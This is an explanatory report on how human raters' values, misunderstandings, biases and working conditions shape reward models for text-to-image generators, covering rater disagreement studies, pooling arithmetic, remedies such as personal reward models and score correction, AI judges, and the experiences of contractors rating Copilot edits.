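Two people may score a picture differently because they hold different values, because they understood the question differently, or because one of them had no opinion and made up an answer. The cause matters to a developer because more ratings can average out made-up answers if they are random, and a better question can clear up a misunderstanding, but neither will remove a difference in values.

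The best candidate for a real difference is an image whose prompt included a racial slur against Black people. Every Black rater who judged it called it safe, and every non-Black rater called it unsafe. This reverses the usual pattern, so a general habit of giving higher scores can't explain it. It's only one image out of 1,000, but a complete split suggests that the groups had different experiences of how people use the word.

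Unclear questions must account for some of the remaining disagreement. DIVE asked raters how harmful "others" would find an image without saying who they were, so one rater may have pictured the general public and another the people in the image. Asking the same rater twice wouldn't reveal this problem, because if one rater always treats a distorted face as harmful and another never does, both will answer consistently.

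Improvised answers are easier to detect when people are asked the same question more than once. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers in two datasets used in research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both datasets consist of text, not images. In one, a person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The other included three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent but differently worded. People gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart 16.7 per cent of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

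The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 written prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as harm to children, compared with random selections of that person's scores. They report that leaving out the less consistent raters reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

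The paper's appendix gives a smaller number. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11 per cent, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent, so the headline figure may combine the two.

The measure can also mistake careful rating for inconsistency, because Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that ranged from harmless to very harmful. A careful rater might give a mild question about child safety a 5 and a dangerous one a 95 and be counted as inconsistent, while someone who gave both a 90 would be counted as consistent. That could help explain why the "consistent" raters' scores were 13 points higher on average. The test shows that the choice of raters can change the verdict, but it doesn't show that the excluded raters had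 no real opinions.

Improvised answers are also a poor explanation for DIVE's group differences. Random answers would blur a difference between groups, and could create one only if one group improvised more than another. In the *PluriHarms* data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that ethnicity, gender, age and education predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

The same data suggest that group differences should not be overstated. Li and colleagues found that raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3 per cent of the variation in harm scores, or 6.9 per cent when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3 per cent. Race and ethnicity did not predict scores on their own, although they affected how strongly people reacted to prompts about harm to children. The prompts differed so much in severity that traits could explain only a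 limited share of the variation. Raters' backgrounds may also affect judgments of pictures and text differently, so these results don't overturn DIVE's.

### Differences in appeal and depiction

People from different places also disagree about whether a picture is appealing or true to life. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 65,000 judgments from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The study used real photographs and generated images of six things, including cars, cooking pots and storefronts. One person from each region judged each item.

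Outsiders were often more willing than locals to accept a stereotype as a fair picture of a region. They more often said that rural scenes and rudimentary buildings represented Africa or Southeast Asia, and that saucy pasta or a "meat-and-potato" meal represented Europe. Locals were more likely to recognise their region in ordinary things, such as a plain bag or a car on an unremarkable street. For the prompt "storefront in Southeast Asia", some pictures that outsiders accepted did not look like storefronts to locals.

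This could affect training even if nobody asks raters about harm. Suppose a developer asks raters who don't live in Africa which of two pictures better matches "a cooking pot in Africa". They may choose the more stereotyped picture in good faith, and the reward model will learn to score the stereotype as a better match to the prompt. Hall and colleagues did not train a reward model to test this.

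The researchers found that annotators agreed less about which picture was more appealing than about which looked more like a reference image, especially when both pictures were high quality. Some of this may reflect individual taste rather than regional differences, because each region had only 15 to 25 annotators. The generators were older and had obvious faults, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. The researchers recommend telling raters whether to follow a set definition or their own view, which would at least make disagreements easier to interpret.

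### What pooling does to a minority

Most reward models learn from everyone's choices together, without knowing who made them. Imagine two pictures of a secretary. Picture A is slightly more polished but relies on a stereotype, and picture B doesn't. Four-fifths of the raters belong to a group that chooses A with probability 0.65. The other fifth belong to a group that chooses A with probability only 0.20, because the stereotype bothers them. Across the whole pool, the probability of choosing A is:

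0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.52 + 0.04 = 0.56

The raters as a whole favour A, although the minority chooses B four times in five. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the majority's choices alone would give A a lead of ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62 points, while the minority's alone would give B a lead of 1.39. Together they give A a lead of 0.24. The reward model would learn the same lead if every rater in both groups chose A with probability 0.56, so no one can tell from the score that a minority objects. Collecting more votes from the same mix of people would only make the estimate of 0.56 more precise.

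Training can then widen A's lead, as with the warm portraits. If the base model produces A and B equally often and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the ideal trained generator produces A about 92 per cent of the time. People in the minority would choose B in 80 per cent of comparisons but get it only about 8 per cent of the time.

The result depends on how many people the developer recruits from each group. The pool is evenly split when the minority makes up a third of it, and favours B when the minority's share is larger. With equal numbers from both groups, raters would choose B 57.5 per cent of the time, even though nobody's opinion had changed. A developer can train on each group's ratings separately, but still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

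Screening raters for agreement makes the problem worse. In this example, majority raters choose A, the pool's overall preference, 65 per cent of the time, while minority raters choose it only 20 per cent of the time, so screening will mostly remove minority raters. If it removes all of them, the share of choices for A rises from 56 to 65 per cent, and the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree rises from 50.7 to 54.5 per cent.

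## What reduces rater-driven bias?

Rater bias can enter through the question raters read and grow at every later step, so researchers have tried remedies throughout the training process. Early remedies have an advantage because developers can adjust scores later but can't recover opinions that nobody collected.

### Changing the question

Rewording raters' instructions costs almost nothing and may reduce bias. In the study by Mannering and colleagues, attractiveness had less influence on people who ranked faces by fidelity than on those who ranked them by aesthetic preference. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 3 times in 100 (p = 0.028). But the bias was still statistically significant under both instructions.

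The simulated leaderboards give a rough idea of how much the instruction's wording helped, which a p-value doesn't show. When the generated faces were 34 points more attractive than the photographs, they led by 131 Elo points under the aesthetic instruction and 117 under the fidelity one. When the photographs were about 10 points more attractive, the photographs led by 24 Elo points under the aesthetic instruction and trailed by 3 under the fidelity one. Solving for the effect of attractiveness, as before, gives about 3.6 Elo points per point of attractiveness under the aesthetic instruction and 2.6 under the fidelity one. The fidelity instruction therefore removed perhaps a quarter of the effect, though the study had only 47 people.

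The procedure may matter as well as the wording. Raters for *ImageReward* described each image and scored its qualities before ranking the images, and their rankings had to be consistent with their scores. Mannering and colleagues suggest that this made raters concentrate on quality and spend longer on each image. In their own study, slower participants showed less attractiveness bias, but the difference was not significant. Of the five preference models they tested, ImageReward had the weakest link to attractiveness, and the link disappeared when they gave the model a detailed caption for each face.

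This is suggestive, but ImageReward also differs from the others in its starting model and training images, and nobody has changed only the procedure. The procedure also didn't protect against other biases. In tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues, raising ImageReward's score turned about three-quarters of the non-White people in the images White. A fidelity question also has a drawback, because asking which pictures look well made doesn't tell a developer which ones people enjoy.

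### Widening the pool

Balanced recruitment prevents one group from outvoting the rest simply because more of its members signed up. Rastogi and colleagues recruited raters this way for DIVE, their dataset of harm ratings. They also let raters answer "unsure", which should reduce made-up answers, and used attention checks to find careless raters.

Each participant was paid $22.50 for about 50 images, or roughly 45 cents per image. Paying the 637 people in the main analysis cost about $14,300 for 1,000 images. Ban and colleagues got most of their improvement from 100,000 votes. At DIVE's price, one rating for each of 100,000 items would cost about $45,000, and 32 ratings for each would cost over $1.4 million. Choosing between two pictures takes less time than answering DIVE's questions, so both totals would be lower in practice, but the second would still be 32 times the first.

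Even 32 ratings per image, spread over DIVE's 30 groups, provide only about one rating per group. People within a group often disagree, so one rating is weak evidence of how the group sees the image. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same dilemma for text models. Averages can hide differences between subgroups, while finer divisions add sampling error and invite unsupported assumptions about the people in each group.

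Repeated rating also helps only if the developer keeps the disagreement, most of which Ma and colleagues discarded before they trained HPSv3.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

If raters score aesthetics, detail and match to the prompt separately, a developer can give aesthetics less weight for portraits and more for wallpaper. The aim here is to give developers that control rather than to make the reward model more accurate. Collins and colleagues found that finer feedback improves reward models only under some conditions.

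*Personalize at Test Time* combines existing reward models, with weights fitted to one user's choices. The researchers first tested the method on five invented users, whose choices followed a fixed weighted sum of the reward models' scores. The fitted combination predicted about 90 per cent of held-out choices and beat the best single score for all five users. This shows that the fitting works when taste is a weighted sum of the available scores, but real people may care about something that none of the scores measures.

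A halo effect is harder to remove this way, because one quality influences judgments of another. Raters who find a face attractive may also give it a higher score for detail. MPS, which learned from four separate kinds of score, still had a correlation of 0.49 with the "attractive" edit.

### Reward models for groups

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes how developers can group raters by demographics or by patterns in their choices, then fit a separate reward model to each group. One way to combine the models is a max-min rule, which trains the generator to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst.

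In the earlier example of two pictures of a secretary, training on the pooled score produced the stereotyped picture A 92 per cent of the time. Members of the majority, who choose A with probability 0.65, then get the picture they would choose 63 per cent of the time (0.92 × 0.65 + 0.08 × 0.35). Members of the minority, who choose A with probability 0.20, get theirs 25 per cent of the time. Under the max-min rule, the generator makes A and B equally often, so both groups get the picture they would choose 50 per cent of the time. Protecting the minority in this way lowers the average over all raters from 55 to 50 per cent.

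The rule works only if the groups' results are on a common scale, such as these percentages. Bradley-Terry scores don't provide one, because only the gaps between them matter. The method also relies on stable and coherent groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* objects that preferences shift and that group membership can be ambiguous or confidential. DIVE supports the objection, since agreement within even its most cohesive group was only 0.33.

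### Reward models for one person

A personal reward model avoids having to define groups. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two recent generators, FLUX.2 and Nano Banana. About 15 people rated each image on a sliding scale from bad to excellent. Their model, PAMELA, uses the image, the prompt, the person's demographic details, and a list of numbers that it learns for each person.

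A new user has no such list, so they first rate 15 images. The software averages the numerical descriptions of those images, giving more weight to the ones the user rated highly, and finds the five people in the training data with the most similar averages. It then combines their lists into one for the new user.

For new users, PAMELA correctly predicted which of two images a person had rated higher in 66.3 per cent of cases, compared with 64.3 per cent for HPSv3. The gain is small, and some of it may come from training on ratings from the same project. Many of the errors involved images that the person had rated almost equally. When the researchers excluded close ratings, accuracy rose to nearly 80 per cent.

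A harder test used only pairs of images that two people had ranked in opposite orders, where personalisation matters most. A model that gives each image the same score for everyone will agree with exactly one of the two people, so it gets half of these right. PAMELA got 61.4 per cent right for people whose earlier ratings it had trained on, and 55.2 per cent for new users. So it learns something about individual taste, but for new users it is only about five percentage points better than a model with no personalisation.

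Maerten and colleagues also used PAMELA to tailor images to six people in its training data. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, FLUX.2-dev drew each one, and the one PAMELA scored highest became the basis for the next round, for up to five rounds. The researchers did the same with HPSv3, then collected 7,650 blind comparisons.

| Images compared | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Steered by PAMELA for the person judging | 1065 |
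| Steered by PAMELA for someone else | 1038 |
| Original image | 1016 |
| Steered by HPSv3 | 959 |

At these ratings, a person would choose the image made for them over the original about 57 per cent of the time, and over one made for someone else about 54 per cent. Nearly half of the improvement over the original therefore didn't come from matching personal taste. The researchers didn't train a generator on PAMELA's scores, so it's unclear whether the gain would persist under heavier optimisation.

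Some methods describe a user's taste in words. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) presents a model that infers a user's criteria from a few past choices, writes them out and applies them to new pictures without further training. A user could in principle read those criteria and object to them.

Personalisation does not remove prejudice from a user's preferences. If someone consistently prefers pictures in which the doctor is White, an accurate personal model will learn to supply them. Personalisation keeps other users' tastes from shaping a person's images, which helps with light or composition, but it does not stop the model from leaving out people whom the user would rather not see.

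### Training on matched pictures

Counterfactual images are a more direct way to change what a reward model learns about people. When Cai and colleagues marked the woman as preferred in every matched pair, the share of men in the resulting videos fell from 90 to 65 per cent.

They chose this deliberate counter-bias over a neutral reward model because the generator already favoured men. They argue that a neutral reward would reinforce the imbalance. The formula for ideal training suggests something milder, which is that a neutral reward would leave the imbalance alone. If men and women score the same, the odds of 9 to 1 don't change. To bring them to 1 to 1, women's pictures need a score advantage, d, that satisfies:

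e^(d/β) = 9, so d = β ln 9 ≈ 2.2β

At β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.22 would be enough. An unbiased reward model therefore won't correct the bias of a generator that was biased before training on feedback began.

The correction was also uneven. When prompts specified an ethnicity, the final share of men was about 55 per cent in videos of East Asian people and 70 per cent in videos of Black people, although the two shares had started only about three points apart. Cai and colleagues suggest that developers could look for the mixture of man-preferred and woman-preferred pairs that gives the best balance without making the pictures worse, but they did not test any mixtures. Matched pairs also correct bias only in the attributes that someone thought to vary, and for race it isn't clear what a perfectly matched picture would be.

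### Correcting the score afterwards

A developer who already has a reward model can try to subtract the bias from its scores. Mannering and colleagues start from the rule that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. For all other prompts, a face's attractiveness should not help predict its score.

Mutual information measures how far a set of scores departs from this ideal. For attractiveness A and corrected score Ŝ, it is:

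I(A; Ŝ) = E[ ln( p(A, Ŝ) / ( p(A) p(Ŝ) ) ) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of finding a particular attractiveness and score together. The bottom is what that probability would be if the two were unrelated. When they are unrelated, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the mutual information are both 0. The researchers estimate these probabilities from a sample of generated faces, using a separate model to predict each face's attractiveness.

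Setting every score to the same number would also make the mutual information zero, but the scores would be useless. The loss therefore penalises changes to the original score S as well:

Loss = ‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

A larger λ removes more of the dependence on attractiveness and allows bigger changes to the scores. The correction itself is a straight line:

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

Here β₀ and β₁ are fitted numbers, unrelated to the penalty strength β. If attractive faces score too high, β₀ is negative and lowers the score in proportion to attractiveness, while β₁ shifts all scores equally.

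The researchers fitted the two numbers on 1,000 images from a generator and tested them on another 9,000. For HPSv3's scores of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with predicted attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. With a linear correction, this means a face one standard deviation more attractive than average loses about a quarter of a standard deviation in score. That change is modest, and the correction needs no new ratings and little computation.

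But Mannering and colleagues corrected only the scores, and did not train a generator on them or show that its faces would stop becoming more attractive. Even a correlation of 0.09 across ordinary pictures could matter, because training amplifies small advantages. Training also pushes the generator towards pictures unlike the 1,000 used for the fit. The generator might then produce faces that people find attractive but that the predictor does not score as attractive.

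In the predictor's training labels, attractiveness partly overlaps with looking young and female, so the correction could lower the scores of young women's faces in general. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the correction inherits the predictor's biases and does not change the preference data. They consider the effect of wording their more durable result.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

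An AI judge receives the prompt, the images and written instructions, then scores the images or chooses one. Developers use its judgments instead of human ratings or alongside them. For instance, the AI judge can check counting and spelling while people judge appeal.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Make Text-to-Image Generative Models Align Better*, replaced human raters entirely with OpenAI's GPT-4V, which scored four images per prompt for match to the prompt, aesthetics, fidelity and harmlessness, and explained each score. The scores yielded 1.2 million preference choices at a much lower cost than human annotation. A reward model trained on these choices predicted people's choices 66.3 per cent of the time on the ImageReward test, 79.4 on HPD v2 and 67.1 on Pick-a-Pic. HPS v2, which was trained on people's choices, scored 65.7, 83.3 and 67.4 on the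 same tests.

An AI judge can stand in for raters if the aim is to predict what people usually pick, but it is a doubtful way to reduce their biases. Its success is measured by agreement with human choices, and a judge that agreed perfectly would also reproduce the preference for attractive faces.

AI feedback can still carry human raters' preferences. *Boost Your Own Human Image Generation Model via Direct Preference Optimization* (Na, Kim and Lee, 2024) uses what it calls AI feedback. The generator makes a pool of portraits for each prompt, and PickScore selects the best and worst as a preference pair. PickScore was trained on the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users, so their tastes shape the new portraits even though no one has looked at them. Removing human raters entirely doesn't guarantee neutrality either, since Abdel Magid and colleagues found demographic skews in CLIP and VQAScore.

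Rastogi and colleagues tested whether an AI judge could represent particular demographic groups. They gave a small version of Google's Gemma, with 4 billion weights, the same images and instructions as DIVE's raters. In some runs they also told it to answer as a member of a given group, such as Gen X Asian women. They measured how similarly the judge and the group's members ordered the images, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.024 without the demographic description and 0.23 with it. Adding examples of human ratings made little further difference.

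The increase is tenfold mainly because the starting correlation, 0.024, was so close to zero that the judge was hardly doing the task without the description. With it, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.25 for every gender, age band and ethnicity. Such an even rise could mean that the longer prompt just made the judge better at rating harm. To show that it had learned a group's view, the researchers would need to show that a judge answering as a Black woman agrees with Black women more than with White men. The averages they report don't include this comparison. The model was also small even for 2025, so today's much stronger models may do better.

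Compared with the diverse pool of raters, the automated safety classifiers LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma both missed many bias images. Both classifiers and the majority of policy raters agreed that 307 of DIVE's 450 bias images were safe and only 16 were unsafe. For the 300 sexual images, they agreed that 115 were safe and 51 were unsafe. DIVE over-represents images that policy raters had passed, which inflates the agreement on safe images, but stereotypes still seem harder for these classifiers to recognise than nudity.

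In a newer test with similar results, *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge whether images showed social bias. Gemini's judgments matched human annotations 92.7 per cent of the time for open generators but only 69.5 per cent for proprietary ones. The researchers think agreement was high for open generators because they tended to produce neutral pictures, which are easy to judge. They used human annotations for their main results.

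AI judges are more reliable when asked only who appears in a picture, as the gender labels used by Cai and colleagues show. Individual models still gave unstable answers, so the researchers relied on a vote of three. A developer can therefore use AI judges to count men and women across thousands of pictures, but letting them decide whether a picture demeans someone is much riskier.

### Bias or taste?

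All these methods require someone to decide what counts as an error. Mannering and colleagues want scores to ignore attractiveness unless the prompt mentions it. This seems reasonable for "a photo of a face", but prompts also often leave out warm light, sharp focus and pleasing composition. If a developer applied the same rule to those qualities, the reward model would have little left to reward. So the rule alone can't explain why a preference for attractive faces is a bias while a preference for warm light is a matter of taste.

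Whether a rater's choice counts as bias may depend on the question the rater was asked. A rater who is swayed by an attractive face has made a mistake if the task is to judge fidelity, but has answered correctly if the task is to click the image they personally prefer. On this view, much of what researchers call bias in Pick-a-Pic is a mismatch between the question its users answered and what developers later used the answers for.

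A sincere preference can still harm someone else. A preference for warm light harms no one, but when a generator turns a preference for White doctors into its usual output, people of other races are left out of the pictures, including those they request themselves. This is a reason to treat preferences about people more strictly than preferences about light, even when raters hold both equally sincerely. Attractiveness falls in between, since it concerns people, but many users would choose a good-looking face for an advertisement and see nothing wrong with it.

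When Maerten and colleagues steered images towards the predicted taste of younger people, the colours became more saturated. They conclude that reward models which treat strong colour as quality are biased towards the groups that dominate their training data. A young user who likes vivid colour isn't making an error, but the preference becomes a bias when a developer collects ratings mainly from young people and applies them to everyone.

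Setting a target for representation involves a similar decision. Cai and colleagues measure gender bias as the distance from an equal split, but they call this a diagnostic benchmark and not a claim about how the world is or should be. A developer who wants to correct pictures of doctors could aim for equal numbers, the actual share of men in the profession, or the share in the user's country. If the generator starts with 90 per cent men and β is 0.1, pictures of women need an advantage of 0.22 to reach a target of 50 per cent men, or 0.18 to reach 60 per cent. The formula works with any target, including the original 90 per cent, so the developer has to choose one on other grounds.

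## What do raters see at work, and what can they refuse?

Most remedies for bias rely on raters who have time to think, understand the question and can point out problems. Whether they can do this depends on their working conditions. A leak in September 2026 showed one image-rating job in unusual detail.

### Rating edits of strangers' photographs

*Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes how contractors rate picture edits made by Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. Cox obtained instruction guides, real users' prompts and pictures, and posts from the contractors' internal message board, and interviewed a contractor. At least hundreds of people do this work.

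A contractor sees a user's prompt, the photograph the user uploaded and two edits by Copilot, then picks the better edit. TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos* lists four criteria: whether Copilot made the requested change, left the rest of the picture alone, avoided visible defects and produced a good picture overall. If a user asks Copilot to add a cup to a table, the cup should be the only difference.

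Contractors who can't decide are told to "go with your first impression", because people can sense differences in quality that are hard to put into words. This is reasonable advice for spotting misplaced shadows, but a first impression of a portrait also includes how attractive the person is. The advice could therefore strengthen the bias that Mannering and colleagues found, although they did not test this wording.

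Contractors reported that some tasks included requests to sexualise women in uploaded photographs, sexual photographs apparently taken without the subject's knowledge, and material promoting eating disorders. At least one prompt seemed intended to produce a suggestive picture of young girls. The person Cox interviewed said that faces were always visible and that many prompts were "sexual in nature and dubiously consensual". Raters can rarely tell from a photograph and a prompt whether the person pictured agreed to the photograph or the edit.

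This is good evidence that such tasks exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. People are more likely to post on a message board about a disturbing photograph than about a photograph of a cup, and the word "many" comes from one anonymous worker.

### Judging quality without judging harm

The contractors' job was to judge quality, not to flag offensive requests. One complained that it was "hard to take things seriously" when the work meant deciding which edit had sexualised a woman as requested. Following the prompt was one of the criteria, so an edit that toned down such a request would tend to lose to one that carried it out.

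The rules for *ImageReward* usually put harmlessness before match to the prompt, so under them the same person might have had to choose the other edit. Whether raters comparing two pictures must reward a harmful one therefore depends on the criteria the developer sets.

The effect of the Copilot contractors' choices on Copilot is less clear. Microsoft may have trained a reward model on them, or only used them to compare two versions of its editor. Either use could favour an editor that complies more fully with sexualised requests, unless Microsoft removed these tasks before using the ratings.

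A button for reporting a task would take seconds to use and wouldn't interfere with the quality rating. Microsoft may have filters that stop most harmful requests earlier, but the contractors were looking at requests that had got through. Even with the button, a developer might reasonably leave safety to policy raters with written rules and let everyone else judge quality, since people disagree widely about harm, as DIVE showed.

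### What users were told

Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026) reports that a Microsoft spokesperson responded to the investigation by saying the company uses customer data as its terms of use describe, "including to improve our products and enforce our code of conduct". In that response, the spokesperson didn't deny that contractors see users' photographs.

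Microsoft had given users a different impression in a March 2026 post, which described human review as "rare and limited to tightly controlled scenarios such as debugging or preventing misuse" (Microsoft, 2026). Few users would guess from this description that contractors choose the better of two edits, which is neither debugging nor preventing misuse. The words "such as" do allow for other purposes, and human review may well be rare, since a few hundred people can see only a small share of what a popular chatbot's users upload.

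The March post also says that Copilot doesn't use people's prompts, files or chat history to train its foundational models unless they opt in. In an earlier version of Copilot's privacy FAQ, Microsoft said that it did not train Copilot's generative models on uploaded files, whatever the user's privacy settings. A contractor can look at a photograph without anyone training a model on it, so the rating work doesn't necessarily break either promise. But a user who relied on these promises could still be surprised to learn that a stranger had seen the photograph.

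The visible faces are harder to explain, because Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Microsoft would take steps such as blurring faces when it used images from conversations for AI training. Microsoft may not count rating as training, or it may have changed its practice since 2024. Blurring would also prevent contractors from judging whether Copilot preserved a face. Microsoft could ask volunteers to supply photographs for rating instead, but their requests would probably differ from those of ordinary users, making the ratings less useful.

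Text is easier to make anonymous than photographs. Raters can often judge a chatbot's reply after names are removed from the conversation, but the face in a photograph may be what the user wants to edit. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that hundreds of contractors read and rate real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through.

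The person in an uploaded photograph has the least control over how it is used. Microsoft lets users decide whether Copilot trains on their conversations, and warns them in its current FAQ not to share images of other people without consent. Both protections depend on the user, so if a man uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a sexualised edit, she has no setting to change. She probably doesn't know that he uploaded it, let alone that a contractor may have compared the results.

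### Warnings and consent for raters

Mannering and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, which is also one of the companies that hire Copilot contractors. Prolific allows disturbing and sexual material but, according to its *Sensitive or disturbing study content*, asks whoever runs a study to warn participants in advance.

A study's organiser can also filter for people willing to see material that may be "harmful, graphic or upsetting". But Prolific's *How do I run a study with sensitive or disturbing content* notes that the filter question doesn't mention sexually explicit content. Someone who answers yes may expect violence but not sexual photographs of strangers.

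Prolific's *Balancing participant wellbeing as AI research evolves* describes further protections for sensitive work, including explicit opt-in, more frequent wellbeing monitoring and pay guidelines for difficult tasks. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't establish which protections the Copilot contractors had. According to TechSpot, those contractors sometimes opened tasks without knowing what they contained, and one who came across a set of covert sexual photographs asked for an unsafe-content warning. Contractors may have received a general warning when the work began, but that wouldn't have helped them decide which tasks to skip.

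Prolific urges particular caution with generative AI because researchers can't fully control what participants see, but it still holds researchers responsible for disturbing content. Bot Mutiny reports that a Copilot contractor quoted part of this guidance on the message board. The lack of control is a real problem when participants use a generator live, but the prompt, photograph and two edits in each Copilot task existed before a contractor opened it. Software could have checked each task first and sent the sexual ones only to people who had agreed to see them. It would have missed some, but the classifiers tested on DIVE's images seemed to recognise nudity more easily than stereotypes.

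All of DIVE's raters agreed beforehand to see harmful content, which shows that advance consent is practical, at least in research. But a developer that offers raters a real choice loses the opinions of those who decline.

Cox notes that social networks have long employed contractors to look at disturbing material. Those moderators can usually remove an abusive picture or pass it to someone who will, whereas the Copilot contractors had to choose the better version. This may make the work harder to bear, but the message board posts aren't enough to establish that. Posts such as "I recoiled", which one contractor wrote after seeing pro-anorexia content, describe immediate reactions rather than lasting effects on mental health.

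### Raters who use AI

Some feedback attributed to human raters comes from AI. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that multiple contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their work for using AI to do it. They worked on ChatGPT, not image generators, in projects that could include more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor said that people use AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. This is one person's impression and leaves out anyone who wasn't caught, so the share of contractors using AI could be small or large.

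Two of the three OpenAI contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, a company that supplies people to train AI. Mercor said that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. Prolific's *Can I use AI assistance tools in my submission* sets out a similar ban, except where a study asks for an AI tool.

Enforcing such rules is difficult. On the OpenAI projects, some contractors review other contractors' work for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. These reviewers are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or to tell a suspected colleague what raised the suspicion. Withholding the reason makes cheating harder to hide, but it also leaves wrongly suspected contractors less able to defend themselves.

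Catching AI use is probably even harder when raters compare images. A click contains no wording or punctuation to examine, and a fast answer need not suggest AI use, because a contractor who follows advice to trust a first impression should finish quickly anyway. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study* describes checks for behaviour such as copying and pasting or switching browser tabs. A rater could avoid both by showing the pictures to a chatbot on a phone.

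Even a modest amount of secret AI use could matter because copies of the same chatbot tend to make the same choices. Suppose people are evenly split between two edits, A and B, but one rating in five comes from a chatbot that always picks A. A's share of the votes becomes:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60

In the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives A a lead of ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41 points. If the editor originally produced A and B equally often and the penalty strength β is 0.1, ideal training would make it produce A about 98 per cent of the time, even though the human raters had no preference.

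A developer who openly uses an AI judge can test it against people and decide how much weight to give its answers. But when raters secretly submit AI answers, the dataset records them as human preferences. These answers can also make AI judges look more accurate than they are, because developers often test those judges by how well they agree with supposedly human choices.

### Pay, time and the cost of refusing

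Low pay and time pressure make it harder for raters to work carefully and to refuse tasks. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by a union of Google workers and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. Median pay was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which works out to $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance.

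Those hourly rates can overstate what people earn for their time. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available. For example, someone who works 29 hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight hours unpaid earns $435 for 37 hours, or about $11.76 an hour.

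More than half of the data workers given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for, and the study also lists unclear evaluation metrics among their problems. Only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer. AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that workers have little or no access to mental health benefits, even though the job can involve harmful material.

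The survey doesn't cover what Copilot contractors earn or how long they have for each comparison. Its respondents are data workers in general, including a search-quality rater for Google. People with complaints may also have been more willing to answer, and even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of up to about 8 percentage points.

Still, the survey suggests why a formal right to skip a task may be of little use. A worker paid only for completed tasks loses that payment by skipping one, and may wait unpaid for the next. Someone who already struggles with bills may decide to rate the disturbing picture. That financial pressure matters when deciding how far such a rater shares responsibility for the result.

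Speaking out can also be risky. The contractors who told 404 Media about Copilot and OpenAI spoke anonymously because they were not allowed to talk to the press. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want workers to be able to organise without fear of violating restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Users may also not know that contractors see uploaded photographs, because the people who do know may be forbidden to tell them.

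Some raters refuse secretly. A contractor who had trained models for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor had felt guilty about the work at first and wanted to sabotage the training, but doubted that the sabotage made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

The arithmetic mostly supports that doubt. Suppose honest raters prefer edit A 70 per cent of the time, giving A a lead of 0.85 points. If one rater in five clicks at random, A's share falls to 66 per cent and its lead to 0.66. If those raters instead always pick the edit they like less, A's share falls to 62 per cent and its lead to 0.49, so A still wins. The protest makes the ratings less accurate, but the developer sees only ordinary votes and cannot tell that anyone objected.

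## Who is answerable for what raters teach a model?

If a generator sexualises women or turns Black doctors White, its developer could reply that it only followed people's preferences. The strength of that defence depends on what the developer asked raters to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three jobs that raters might be doing, each with different consequences for who is responsible. Coyne writes about language models, but says that nearly all of the analysis extends to other methods that train on human preferences, so it needs little adaptation for image generators.

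### Three accounts of a rater's job

On the first account, called extension, raters apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. A rater who loves dim paintings should still pick the bright photograph if the developer wants bright photographs. The developer can overrule any answer it disagrees with, because the answer was meant to match the developer's view.

On the evidence account, a rating is a reason to believe something, and a developer who ignores it is being irrational. The belief may be about a fact, such as whether a baker's hand has six fingers, or about what a community thinks, such as whether people in Southeast Asia recognise a picture as one of their storefronts.

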